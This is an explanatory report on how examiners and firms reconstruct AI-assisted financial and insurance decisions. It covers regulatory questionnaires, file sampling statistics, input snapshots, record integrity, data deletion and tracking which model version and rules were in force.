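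Morrison Foerster's summary gives some idea of the records involved. Before a bank deploys a system, it may document what the system is for, who can use it, which data it can reach, which actions it can take and when a person must review it. The bank may also govern the new data the system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. These are things a bank "may" do, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. But Schroeder notes that banks typically comply closely with this kind of guidance. A bank that knows which headings its examiner is using will probably prepare for them.

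The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check the results. FINRA offers these as practices to consider and creates no new duty. A separate federal rule requires brokers to keep many business communications for at least three years. Whether it covers a given prompt depends on what the broker used the prompt for.

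Canada's Guideline E-23, from the federal regulator of banks and insurers, counts AI and machine learning methods as models and, unlike the US guidance SR 26-2, doesn't exclude generative AI. From 1 May 2027, institutions should keep an inventory of their models and document them in proportion to the risk.

| | Status | Records | Period or start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Binding law | The loan application and the information used to evaluate it | 25 months for consumer loans |
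| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Binding law | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months. Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Guidance for banks | Inventory and documentation of models, except generative and agentic AI | No retention period |
| OCC framework (US) | Guidance for examiners | Permitted uses, testing, data and other controls | No retention period |
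| FINRA 2026 report (US) | Guidance for brokers | Prompts, outputs and model versions | No retention period |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Regulator's guideline | Inventory and documentation of models, including AI | From 1 May 2027 |

### The insurance questionnaire, exhibit by exhibit

The NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement shows in more detail what an examiner may ask an insurer. Version 5.0, from the end of August 2026, has four exhibits, and a regulator can use any or all of them.

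In Exhibit A, the insurer fills in a grid with a row for each area of its work, such as underwriting, claims, fraud and the review of proposed medical treatment. For each area, it reports how many AI systems it uses and how many it introduced recently. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers and those that could materially affect its finances. It sorts these models into generalised linear models (a long-established statistical method common in insurance pricing), generative or agentic AI, and all others. The insurer also provides an inventory with each model's name, use, risk level and effects.

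If an examination concerns only claims and Exhibit A shows no relevant AI in the claims department, the examiner can stop the AI review there and use the NAIC's ordinary handbook for the rest of the work.

Exhibit B covers the insurer's programme for governing AI, as either a narrative or a checklist. The checklist asks for the document and page where each policy appears, which makes vague assurances harder to give. In the narrative, the insurer explains what its board hears about AI, how it tests models, and whether the testers are independent of the developers. For systems that affect consumers, it also explains whether a human is in the loop, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The question about staff is useful because if an insurer has halved the number of its claims adjusters, those who remain may have little time to question the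 software.

Exhibit C collects fifteen items of information about each high-risk model, including its name and version number, the date it went into use, the date of the last test, its limitations, any regulatory action over it, and whether the insurer can modify it. The insurer sets the criteria for high risk, so it can keep the list of high-risk models short by rating leniently. Examiners can check the ratings in the Exhibit A inventory and ask, for example, why the insurer rated a claim-denial model as moderate risk.

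Exhibit D lists 24 kinds of data, from aerial imagery to weather, and has a row for others. For each kind, the insurer states how a model uses it and whether the data come from inside the company or from a vendor. The list includes age, gender and ethnicity, income, criminal convictions, social media and voice analysis, so the insurer's answers could alert an examiner to the use of a prohibited factor.

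An insurer could complete all four exhibits without opening a customer's file. Exhibit D might show that a model uses income, but not that it received the wrong income for one applicant. Exhibit C covers the version now in production, which may not be the version used for an earlier decision. The question about finding errors comes closest to individual decisions, but the insurer only has to describe its process for finding them.

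That isn't necessarily a fault, because the NAIC meant the supplement to add to its existing handbooks, which also determine which companies examiners question. Market conduct examiners already sample claim files under those handbooks. To learn which of those files involved AI, a sensible first step is to request a list of all decisions in the period, showing which system contributed to each one, what it produced and whether a reviewer changed the result.

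The twelve-state pilot began in March 2026. After version 5.0, the working group planned version 6.0 for October and a vote on version 7.0 at the NAIC's autumn meeting in November. Whether the vote took place as planned is unconfirmed. Each state can modify the questions or add its own, so an insurer has to answer the version its regulator sends.

### The insurers' objections

Insurance trade groups heavily criticised the NAIC's questionnaire before the pilot began, according to Hilton in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The working group collected their proposed edits in a comparison chart, according to NAIC minutes from December 2025, and then discussed them at length. The complaints about burden and confidentiality are the most relevant to an examination.

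The complaint about burden is understandable, since an insurer that sells policies in thirty states could receive thirty versions of the same questions and have to trace the source of every kind of data in every model. To reduce this burden, Version 5.0 lets an insurer offer an existing inventory instead of filling in Exhibit A, send only the relevant parts of a policy document, and refer to an answer it gave another state, which regulators may accept if it is still current. Under Version 5.0, regulators should also cut the questions down for narrow examinations. The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summary of changes adds that pilot companies often received several exhibits because the states were testing the form, and that later requests may be more limited.

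Most of these concessions leave the choice with the regulator, so an insurer cannot rely on them. Version 5.0 also adds questions, including some about explainability and the oversight of vendors' models. The burden may decrease for insurers that use little AI and increase for those that use a lot, which seems appropriate.

Insurers have reason to worry that their answers will reach competitors, and a list of the data behind a fraud model would also be useful to people who commit fraud. The NAIC says regulators will keep the information confidential under the law of the state that requests it, and should cite the relevant statutes when they ask. The strength of that protection depends on each state's law, because a questionnaire can't create a legal privilege.

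The working group also renamed the document, previously called the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool". PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that the group wanted to reduce confusion about the document's purpose, as the supplement isn't a certification, a rating system or a new law. During the pilot, the NAIC (2026) told states that they could still take other action on AI.

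### The state bank examiners' guide

The optional guide for state bank examiners that Pape reported on in September 2026 comes from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. It may matter most to small banks, because few state-supervised banks come near the $30 billion at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant. For many small banks, the guide could be the first official list of questions about AI that they have to answer.

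### Choosing which files to open

Suppose a bank made 40,000 AI-assisted loan decisions last year. In 1,200 of them the applicant scored within ten points of the minimum, and in 400 a reviewer overrode the model. The bank also received 90 complaints. An examiner has time to read perhaps a hundred files, so what the review can establish depends on which files the examiner chooses.

Before choosing cases, the examiner has to check that the bank's list of AI-assisted decisions is complete. If the bank forgot to include a system in its inventory, that system's decisions will be missing from the list, and the examiner can't select them. The examiner can compare the list with the bank's count of all loan applications and ask about the difference. Banks may also disagree about what counts as an AI-assisted decision. A bank that lists only cases where a model gave a score will miss those where the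 loan officer read a summary written by a language model.

A random sample gives every decision the same chance of selection. It is the only one of these approaches that lets the examiner draw conclusions about all 40,000 decisions, provided the examiner, not the bank, selects the files. It is also likely to miss uncommon cases. A random sample of 59 files would contain about two from near the minimum score and would have a 55% chance of containing no overrides.

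Complaints lead the examiner to cases where something may have gone wrong, and one complaint can expose an error that affected many people. But people complain only about problems they can see. The applicant whose income the system misread received a letter about a short credit history, so she may never suspect the real problem. Complaints are also weak evidence of how common an error is, because people who complain differ from those who don't.

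Cases near the threshold deserve extra attention because small errors can change the result. An income error that lowers an applicant's score by thirty points would change the result for someone who should have scored 642, but not for someone who should have scored 750. Equally accurate models are also most likely to disagree on cases near the threshold. An examiner could also pick applicants who scored between 600 and 619 in the days before and after the bank changed its minimum, and check that the bank applied the right minimum to each.

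Overridden cases show when people disagreed with the model and why. The examiner should look at overrides in both directions. If officers often overturn the model's refusals for applicants from one neighbourhood but rarely do so for similar applicants from another, the bank may have a discrimination problem that no test of the model would detect. Imsirovic's request for one example of a changed result is a reasonable minimum, but a company will offer its best one. An examiner learns more by choosing from the full list of overrides.

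If a bank's reviewers never override its model, the model may be excellent, or the reviewers may be unable or afraid to disagree with it. To find out which, the examiner also needs some files in which the reviewer agreed with the model.

### How many clean files are enough

Suppose the examiner opens a random sample of files and finds no defects. How much this proves depends on the size of the sample.

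If a share p of all files is defective, the chance that one randomly chosen file is clean is 1 − p. For n files drawn from a large number, the chance that all are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The examiner wants this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a clean sample would be surprising if the defect rate were really p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a defect rate of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, which rounds up to 59 files.

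| Defect rate to rule out | Clean files needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 7% | 42 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The first two rows match error rates that insurance examiners already use. The NAIC's handbook for market examinations has benchmark error rates of 7% for claims and 10% for most other work. An insurer that exceeds them may have a general problem rather than a few isolated mistakes.

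If 5% or more of the files were defective, a random sample of 59 would contain no defective files less than one time in twenty. People often describe this loosely as being 95% confident that fewer than 5% of files are defective. A clean sample doesn't show that there are no defects. In a year of 40,000 decisions, a 4% defect rate would mean 1,600 defective files, and about one in eleven samples of 59 would include none of them.

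The number 59 also applies only if every file is clean. With one defective file among the 59, the true rate could be almost 8% at the same level of confidence. An examiner who wants to allow for one defect and still rule out a rate of 5% needs 93 files. When the total number of files is small, slightly fewer than 59 clean files are enough. If a bank made only 200 decisions, 51 clean files would rule out ten or more defective ones.

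None of this works for files that the examiner chose because they looked suspicious. But an examiner can sample randomly within a group. If 59 files drawn at random from the 1,200 near the minimum score are all clean, that supports the same conclusion about those 1,200, but not about the other 38,800. An examiner with time for about a hundred files could draw 59 at random from the whole year and choose the rest from complaints, overrides and cases near the threshold. The chosen files could reveal particular errors, but the examiner should exclude them when calculating the overall rate.

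The examiner also has to decide what counts as a defect before opening any files. If a defect means a missing input snapshot, 59 clean files show that the bank keeps its snapshots, but not that the snapshots were accurate or that the decisions were lawful.

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding rare, serious errors. To rule out that a system wrongly denies urgent treatment to one patient in 50,000, an examiner would need to review about 150,000 files and find no such error. It makes more sense to test the system on difficult cases and follow up every serious complaint.

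### The proof drill

All these methods assume that the firm can produce a file when the examiner asks. Firms can test this beforehand with the proof drill, which Bouzoukas proposed in The Regulatory Review. Staff from different departments rebuild one recent case within a set time and put the result in a single packet that an independent reviewer can follow from start to finish. The time limit depends on the risk, and Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. The idea for the drill comes from cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse incidents because a written plan may fail in practice.

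The packet has four parts:

- **What happened.** The input that started the case, the system's output, any human edits and the action taken, all with times.
- **The system in force.** The model or build, its instructions, the settings that shaped its behaviour, and the approval of any important change.
- **The chain of reliance.** The main inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from.
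- **Accountability and learning.** The named owner, the checks that people carried out, how the system was performing at the time, and the reasons for any important change made afterwards.

For the refused loan, the chain of reliance would probably reveal the most. To complete it, the team would have to trace the $1,300 income figure back to its source, which shows $3,100. They could do this only if the bank kept the source, and the concession in Regulation B may allow the bank to discard it. The packet doesn't include the refusal letter, so a bank could pass the drill without noticing that the letter gave a short credit history as the reason.

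The consequential steps that need a drill include deciding where a case goes and how urgently staff treat it, if the AI output changed either. Firms can protect sensitive data by redacting it, controlling access or providing structured summaries, as long as a reviewer can still verify the evidence.

One successful drill proves very little about a firm's other files. If 40% of them were impossible to rebuild, a drill on a randomly chosen case would still succeed 60% of the time. Recent cases are also the easiest to rebuild, because the logs still exist and the staff remember them. A consumer's complaint may arrive a year or more after the decision, after a firm that keeps logs for only six months has deleted them. Firms would learn more by also drilling an old case, and by letting someone outside the team choose it.

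The proposed drill is still useful because a bank that cannot rebuild a single recent case in three days, with its own staff and advance warning, has little reason to think it could rebuild an older one for an examiner. The drill also costs less than most of the alternatives, and a bank can run it without waiting for a regulator to require it.

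## Establishing what information the system had

A bank that has to show what information its credit model received last March can't rely on a printout of the customer's current record. Most business databases keep only the latest value in each field, because staff need little else for their daily work. Since March, the customer may have moved, a clerk may have corrected the income, and a nightly update may have replaced the balance.

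Some values change without anyone editing them. A model may use the applicant's age or the number of months since the last missed payment, which software calculates from stored dates on the day of the decision. If the bank repeats the calculation a year later, the same dates will produce different values.

Backups are of limited use for establishing what data the system had. A nightly backup shows the database as it stood at 02:00, not at 14:02 when the model ran, and many firms overwrite their backups after some weeks or months. Some databases store two dates with every value, one for when it became true and one for when the firm recorded it, so staff can look up what the database contained at any past moment. This works well for the firm's own data but doesn't cover anything the system fetched from outside and didn't save.

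### A credit file that changed after a refusal

Another applicant might apply to the bank with the minimum score of 620. The bank's scorecard would give her 655 points, but it subtracts 45 if she has used more than 80% of her $5,000 credit card limit.

| Date | What happened | Card balance in her credit file | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | The card company reports her balance | $4,600 | |
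| 1 March | She pays off $4,100 | $4,600 | |
| 10 March | The bank obtains the file and refuses the loan | $4,600 | 610 |
| 20 March | The card company reports her new balance | $500 | |
| 14 September | She complains, and the bank checks again | $500 | 655 |

In September the bank seems to have refused someone who scored 35 points above the minimum. Without the March file, an examiner can't tell whether the bank ignored its own score, changed the scorecard or received different data. An examiner who has the file can find the answer in a minute, because it records that she had used 92% of her limit, so the scorecard subtracted 45 points.

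The March file also shows that the balance was 18 days old when the bank used it. Card companies usually report once a month, so probably nobody did anything wrong, though the bank could have asked an applicant so close to the minimum for a recent statement.

A later check can also make a refusal look more justified than it was. If the applicant had missed a payment in May, her September score might also have been below 620, but for a reason that did not exist in March. She can't easily find out for herself what her file showed when she was refused. US law entitles refused applicants to a free copy of their credit file if they ask within 60 days, but the credit bureau sends the file as it stands when they ask. From 20 March, hers would have shown a balance of $500.

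### What an input snapshot holds

An input snapshot should contain the raw data as they arrived and the values that software calculated from them. In this case, that means the balance, the limit and the 92%. A reviewer needs all three to check that the software divided the balance by the limit correctly in March.

The snapshot should include reports from other companies in full, with the supplier's name and reference number, because even details the model never used can reveal a mistake. An old address in a credit report, for example, may show that the report is about somebody else with the same name.

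The snapshot should also record which fields were missing, because software often fills a gap with a zero or an average. If the connection to the credit bureau fails and the software enters zero accounts, the applicant looks like someone who has never borrowed. The snapshot should distinguish a true zero from a blank answer or a failed lookup, and show any value the software substituted.

Each item needs up to three timestamps: when the fact was true, when the firm received it and when the system used it. The card balance was correct as of 20 February, but the firm received it and the system used it on 10 March.

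For a language model, the input is all the text that reached the model, and much of this never enters a customer database. It includes the full prompt, meaning the firm's standing instructions as well as the question an employee typed. It also includes attached documents and any passages that search software retrieved and added. (The version of the prompt or the search index is part of the configuration.)

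For example, a claims adjuster asks a model whether a 200-page policy covers a burst pipe. The search software retrieves five passages, including one that excludes water damage, but misses the one that restores cover for frozen pipes. The model's answer follows from those five passages but is wrong. If the insurer stored only a link to the policy, the examiner would see all 200 pages and couldn't tell why the answer didn't account for the frozen-pipe passage.

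Attached documents can cause a similar problem. Software may cut off a long document at a length limit, or misread a digit when it turns a scan into text. The insurer therefore needs both the original document and the text that reached the model.

Imsirovic of AM Best told the NAIC working group that a modern AI system may also include memory, which carries information from one task to the next. If an insurer's AI agent recorded in memory last year that a customer exaggerates, and uses that note when handling the customer's claim this year, the note is part of this year's input.

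The proof drill in The Regulatory Review requires less, since its packet needs only the key inputs that materially shaped the outcome. That makes the packet easier to read, but a firm often can't tell which inputs will matter when the decision is made. It seems safer to store everything the system received and select the key inputs when somebody asks for the case.

### The examiner's checks

Examiners can test whether a snapshot is complete by comparing it with the model's list of inputs. The NAIC draft suggests that regulators may ask for a data dictionary, which defines each field. If the model uses 32 fields and the snapshot contains 31, the firm has to explain the missing field. For a language model, the supplier's usage log often records the length of each input, which examiners can compare with the length of the stored prompt.

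To check accuracy, the examiner has to compare the snapshot with outside records such as the payslip or the bank statement. For the first applicant, only the payslip shows that the $1,300 in the snapshot is wrong. Automatic checks catch some errors of this kind. Under a draft European rule for drug factories, discussed below, software should warn staff when a manually entered figure is implausible, for instance outside the expected range. Such a check would miss this error because $1,300 is a plausible monthly income. The examiner also works out how old each item was when the system used it and compares that age with the firm's own limit.

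Using accurate, current information may still be unlawful, as when a US bank considers an applicant's divorce in a loan decision. In the EU, a firm that collected data for one purpose may need a separate legal basis to use it for another, so a bank can't assume it may price loans with data it gathered to detect money laundering.

Information can also be lawful but unsuitable for the model. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug maker that used an AI tool to rate the risk of production problems. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When the tool didn't find words it had learned, such as "sterile", it rated problems as low or medium risk, although some should have been high. Quality staff approved each rating because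 each looked reasonable. They noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site, so an examiner who reads one file at a time could miss it too.

The last check is whether the reviewer saw the same material the system used. A loan officer may see a score and a two-line summary while the model used 32 fields. Or the officer may open the live customer record, which a colleague has corrected since the model ran, and approve a score that no longer matches the figures on the screen. Information the system lacked, such as a letter from the applicant's employer, can help the reviewer. But a reviewer who saw only an AI-written summary could not have noticed what it left out. The decision record should therefore show which documents the reviewer opened, and when.

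### Robodebt: correct arithmetic on the wrong kind of income

From 2015, the Australian government used an automated calculation to demand money from welfare recipients, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The calculation was simple arithmetic and didn't use machine learning. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, the scheme aimed to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging".

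Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied a figure for a longer period, typically the whole year. The Department of Human Services spread that figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income recipients had declared.

In a hypothetical case, a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully declared no income while on benefits. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so she seemed to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight she claimed. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (a simplified rule), the department would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, although she owed nothing. The annual figure and the arithmetic were correct, but an annual total doesn't show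 when she earned the money.

Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging effectively assumed stable earnings all year. Stable earnings were unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The department had compared its data with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. According to the inquiry's overview, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces, a mismatch used to trigger a manual review of the file. Under Robodebt, it could lead to a debt without other evidence. People who no longer received benefits had to arrange repayment, and those who didn't respond could face debt collectors.

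The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported in July of that year. In the preface, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable" way to determine entitlement (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The report also found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by the prime minister (Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the Royal Commission. Some of those debts may have been correct, since averaging works for a person whose pay never changes.

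A perfect record of the inputs would not have exposed the problem, because it would have contained the same annual income that the tax office sent, and rerunning the calculation would have produced the same debt. An examiner would have had to ask whether annual income could show what a person earned each fortnight.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, including that the agencies document every step of their data matching and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The second measure addresses the scheme's flaw, income averaging, more directly. But outside scrutiny didn't stop the scheme at the time. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, more than two years before the government gave it up.

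### How medicines inspectors judge a record

Medicines inspectors judge records by whether they are attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, defines these five principles in *Chapter 4*, a draft revision of the European rules on documentation in drug factories. The principles also suit a bank's records quite well.

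| Principle | Meaning in the draft | In the first applicant's loan file |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | One can identify the person or system that did a task, and when | The file shows whether a clerk or a program entered the $1,300 |
| Legible | The information is readable and unambiguous | The field is labelled as monthly income in dollars |
| Contemporaneous | Staff or systems record events as they happen | The bank saves the input when the model runs, not after a complaint |
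| Original | The record is the first capture of the information | The bank keeps the payslip as well as the figure it took from it |
| Accurate | The record is a truthful representation of facts | The income is wrong |

Under the contemporaneous principle, the record should also show "what influenced the decision at that time", which is similar to what an input snapshot is for. PIC/S says manufacturers should treat all data used to make a quality decision as raw data, and it holds them accountable for the integrity of records that AI produces or processes.

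Annex 11, one of two annexes that deal with computers, covers computerised systems in general. Under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), manufacturers need only consider, based on a risk assessment, whether to build in an audit trail, an automatic log of changes and deletions. The draft revision from PIC/S is much stricter. Systems in which users can change data would have to log who made each change, the old and new values, the time and the reason, and no user could edit the log.

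That log covers what people do by hand. It could prove that nobody has edited the income field since March, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the model read it.

Under PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, a new annex on AI, a manufacturer would describe the inputs it expects, including rare variations, before testing a model, and then monitor whether real inputs still fit that description. That might have caught the packaging site's problem. The draft doesn't expressly require a copy of the input for each decision, so a manufacturer would have to look to the documentation chapter for that. The draft also rules out language models for critical uses, which are those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering this exclusion and gathered experts to discuss it in the summer of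 2026.

Inspectors can't yet rely on the drafts. The consultation on all three texts closed in October 2025, and work on the final versions is continuing, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). Pharmaceutical Online reported in November 2026 that Annex 22 had drawn about 1,300 comments and was still a draft. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

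### Showing that nobody changed the record

A bank under examination has a motive to falsify its records. An employee could change $1,300 to $3,100 in an old file, or invent a snapshot that the bank never saved. Three technical measures make this harder, and they work best together.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the code is 64 characters long, however long the file is. Changing a single digit in the file changes the code completely, and no publicly known method can practically produce an altered file with the same code. The bank calculates the hash when it makes the decision. The examiner later calculates it again from the file the bank hands over, and if the two codes match, the file has not changed since the decision.

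A hash can show that a record has not changed, but not that it was accurate, so the file with the wrong income would still pass the check. A hash also proves little if the same employee can replace both the file and its stored hash. The bank should therefore keep the hashes where the people who manage the files can't change them. Hashing each file separately doesn't reveal that one is missing, but a firm can include the previous record's hash in each new record. Removing a record from the middle then breaks the chain. Somebody who controls the whole chain could still rebuild it undetected unless the firm regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider.

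When a person signs on paper for an electronic record, PIC/S suggests printing the record's hash on the signature page, so that a later change to the record invalidates the signature.

To obtain a trusted timestamp, the firm sends the hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. The service never sees the applicant's data. EU law presumes that the time on a qualified timestamp, one from an approved provider, is correct. A timestamp shows that the file existed by the stated time, but not that the system used it. If the bank writes a false snapshot in September and has it stamped, the stamp proves only that the snapshot existed in September. A stamp from 10 March, minutes after the decision, is much better evidence, because nobody yet knew that the applicant would complain.

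Write-once storage prevents files from being changed or deleted before a set date. US brokers had to use it for many electronic records until the Securities and Exchange Commission amended its rule in 2022 to allow a full audit trail instead. Write-once storage preserves whatever the firm puts into it, including mistakes, and it can't show what happened to the data beforehand or whether the firm stored every case.

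None of these measures replaces checking the firm's records against a source outside the firm. If the credit bureau still has its own copy of the report it sent on 10 March, an examiner can compare it with the firm's copy.

### Keeping inputs and deleting personal data

Storing inputs takes little space, but it creates a privacy risk. Snapshots of 40,000 loan decisions, at 200 kilobytes each, would fit on a cheap memory stick, and anyone who stole it would have the income and debts of 40,000 people.

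The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to use no more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can ask a firm to erase their data, but the firm may refuse where a law requires it to keep the data or where it needs the data for legal claims. These exceptions reduce the conflict with record-keeping, since a bank that must keep a loan application can do so. The harder cases involve data that no law requires the bank to keep, such as a customer's entire medical history that an employee pasted into a prompt. The possibility that an examiner might ask for that history is a weak reason to store it for ten years.

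The best remedy is to give the system less information. If a model is used only to check whether a treatment took place, the insurer can send it two pages of the medical record instead of ninety, and has only those two pages to store. Sending too little is also a risk, because the 88 omitted pages might contain a fact that would have changed the decision.

A request for correction is easier to handle. When the first applicant points out that she earned $3,100, the bank should correct its live database but keep $1,300 in the snapshot, with a note that the figure was wrong. The snapshot records what the system received, so changing it would destroy the evidence of the bank's mistake.

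Firms can also limit who sees a snapshot by replacing names with codes, keeping the key elsewhere and letting only a few employees open complete files. If they give the examiner a summary instead of the file, as the proof drill allows, the summary has to be specific enough to check. "Income below the required level" would be too vague, because nobody could compare it with a payslip.

If a document already exists in another archive, the firm can store its location and hash instead of a second copy, but the hash can't restore the document if somebody deletes the original. A hash can also reveal deleted data, such as a person's income, because anyone who has the hash can calculate the hash of every plausible income and see which one matches. A firm that keeps hashes after deleting the data should therefore add a long random number to each value before hashing it, and delete that number with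 the data.

Write-once storage is designed to prevent deletion, so some firms encrypt each case with its own key and destroy the key when the retention period ends, which leaves the file unreadable. Whether that counts as erasure may depend on the regulator and on how well the firm controlled copies of the key. Deletion is also a difficulty with AI memory. Imsirovic told the NAIC working group that insurers need to know whether they can correct or delete information in a system's memory when a policyholder asks.

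This works better if the firm sets a deletion date when it creates the snapshot, and suspends deletion if a complaint, lawsuit or examination begins. The draft PIC/S chapter would have manufacturers follow a documented disposal process, restrict who can delete records and guard against deleting the wrong ones. A short log of deletions, without the personal data, lets an examiner distinguish a snapshot that the firm deleted on schedule from one that went missing soon after a complaint.

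## Establishing which model and rules were in force

The bank's file on the applicant with 612 points might name the model as Consumer Score 4, but that wouldn't explain the refusal, which happened because the bank had raised its minimum score the day before. An examiner has to establish the whole configuration in force, because most of its parts can change without anyone renaming the model.

### What can change under the same name

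| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The bank retrains the model on newer loans and keeps the name |
| Decision threshold | The bank raises the minimum score from 600 to 620 |
| Data preparation | Software fills a blank field with an average instead of a zero |
| Business rules | The bank starts sending all self-employed applicants to a loan officer |
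| Prompt | An insurer tells its language model to be wary of claims on new policies |
| Search index | Staff upload new policy wording, so the model receives different passages |
| Tools and permissions | An AI agent that could only look up claims can now pay them |
| Supplier's update | The supplier puts a new model behind a name the firm already uses |

The risk department may set the threshold while IT prepares the data and claims staff edit the policy library, so one release log rarely covers every change. A change in data preparation is easy to miss because the model itself stays the same. If the software used to enter zero for a blank "years in current job" and now enters the average of six, an applicant who left the field blank could score thirty points higher.

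Suppliers can also change the software around a model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says the weights behind each model ID stay fixed, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a more noticeable change on 25 September 2026, when the company fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier. An insurer that used GPT-6 Sol to assess photographs of damaged cars on 24 and 26 September would have recorded the same model name before and after the fix. OpenAI recommended that customers who use images rerun their tests, though after a similar fix to GPT-5.4 in March it had told them no action was needed.

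A firm can record which model and rules were in force by listing every part of the configuration with its version, numbering the list and storing that number with each decision. A hash of the list would show whether somebody altered it later. The number is only useful if the firm also keeps the old prompts, rules and settings that the list refers to.

### From a timestamp to a test result

For the refused loan, the examiner would hope to find a series of records like this one.

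| Date and time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Test report | Results of applying a minimum of 620 to last year's applications |
| 25 February | Approval | The credit committee approves 620 for consumer loans |
| 2 March, 09:00 | Release log | The minimum changes from 600 to 620 |
| 3 March, 14:02 | Decision record | Score 612, minimum 620, loan refused |

The examiner starts with the decision and works backwards. The last release before the decision at 14:02 on 3 March set the minimum at 620, which matches the decision record. The examiner then looks for an approval of that exact change, dated before the release, and for a test of what the committee approved. The test is often the hardest to match to the release. If the bank tests version 4.1 of a model, fixes a bug and releases version 4.2, the test report covers a version the bank never used to make decisions. A useful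 report would also have shown the committee how many more people the bank would refuse.

Timestamps from different logs also have to be comparable. Many servers record universal time, which is five hours ahead of New York in early March, so a decision made in New York at 21:30 on 2 March is logged as 3 March. The release log may also give the time when staff issued a change, although some servers loaded it later. For a decision made within minutes of a release, the examiner needs the setting that the scoring software itself recorded.

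### Two versions on the same day

Firms often introduce a new version gradually, so that a fault affects fewer people and staff can compare the two versions. While both are running, reviewers can't tell from a decision's date which one was used.

Suppose that in June the bank sends 10% of applications to version 5 of its model and the rest to version 4. On 10 June, version 5 gives one applicant 615 points, and the bank refuses her a loan. Version 4 would have given her 626, enough for approval.

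An examiner who knew only the date would guess version 4, with a 90% chance of being right. Knowing that the applicant was refused changes the odds only a little. If the refusal rate is 20% under version 4 and 40% under version 5, every 100 decisions that day include, on average, 18 refusals from version 4 and 4 from version 5. The chance that a refusal came from version 5 is then 4 in 22, or about 18%, so the examiner would still guess version 4, which is wrong in this case.

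The bank may be able to work out which version scored an application from its rule for dividing them, such as sending every application whose number ends in 0 to version 5. This requires a history of the rule, since the bank may have extended version 5 to half of all applications at noon. Even then, the result will be wrong if version 5 crashed for twenty minutes and the software sent its applications to version 4. It's much safer for the software to write the version into the decision record when it calculates the score.

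The bank also needs an approval and a test result for each version, and ideally an approval of the rollout itself. This applicant was denied a loan because of the last digit of her application number, and someone at the bank should have considered beforehand that this could happen.

### Failures and the traces they leave

An approval dated after the release is the easiest failure to see. If the committee approved the new minimum on 6 March, the bank used it for four days without permission. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a secretary who dated the minutes when typing them, or there may have been an emergency. Under the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, validation generally comes before a model's first use, but an urgent business need may justify an exception. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider controls such as restricting its use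 or monitoring it more closely. So the examiner can ask what the bank did during those four days and how many people it refused.

If someone changes a threshold outside the release process, the release log will have no entry for it, but an examiner can still detect the change from the bank's decisions. For each day, the examiner can list the lowest score the bank approved and the highest it refused. If the lowest approved score is about 600 until 1 March and never below 620 afterwards, somebody changed the minimum on about 2 March. This works only if enough applicants score near the minimum and loan officers can't make exceptions. Comparing the settings database's edit history with the release log is more direct, because every edit should have a matching release.

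Suppliers of language models often offer an alias, a name that points to whichever version the supplier currently chooses. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI moved several aliases for its audio models to versions from December and published the names of the older ones, so customers could see what had changed. Its alias chat-latest is harder to trace because OpenAI updated it in June, August, October and November without naming a dated version in the log. OpenAI does, however, recommend other models for business use. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a customer asked when "gpt-4o" had started pointing to a particular version. One reply listed the version each alias pointed to at the time, but gave no dates for the moves.

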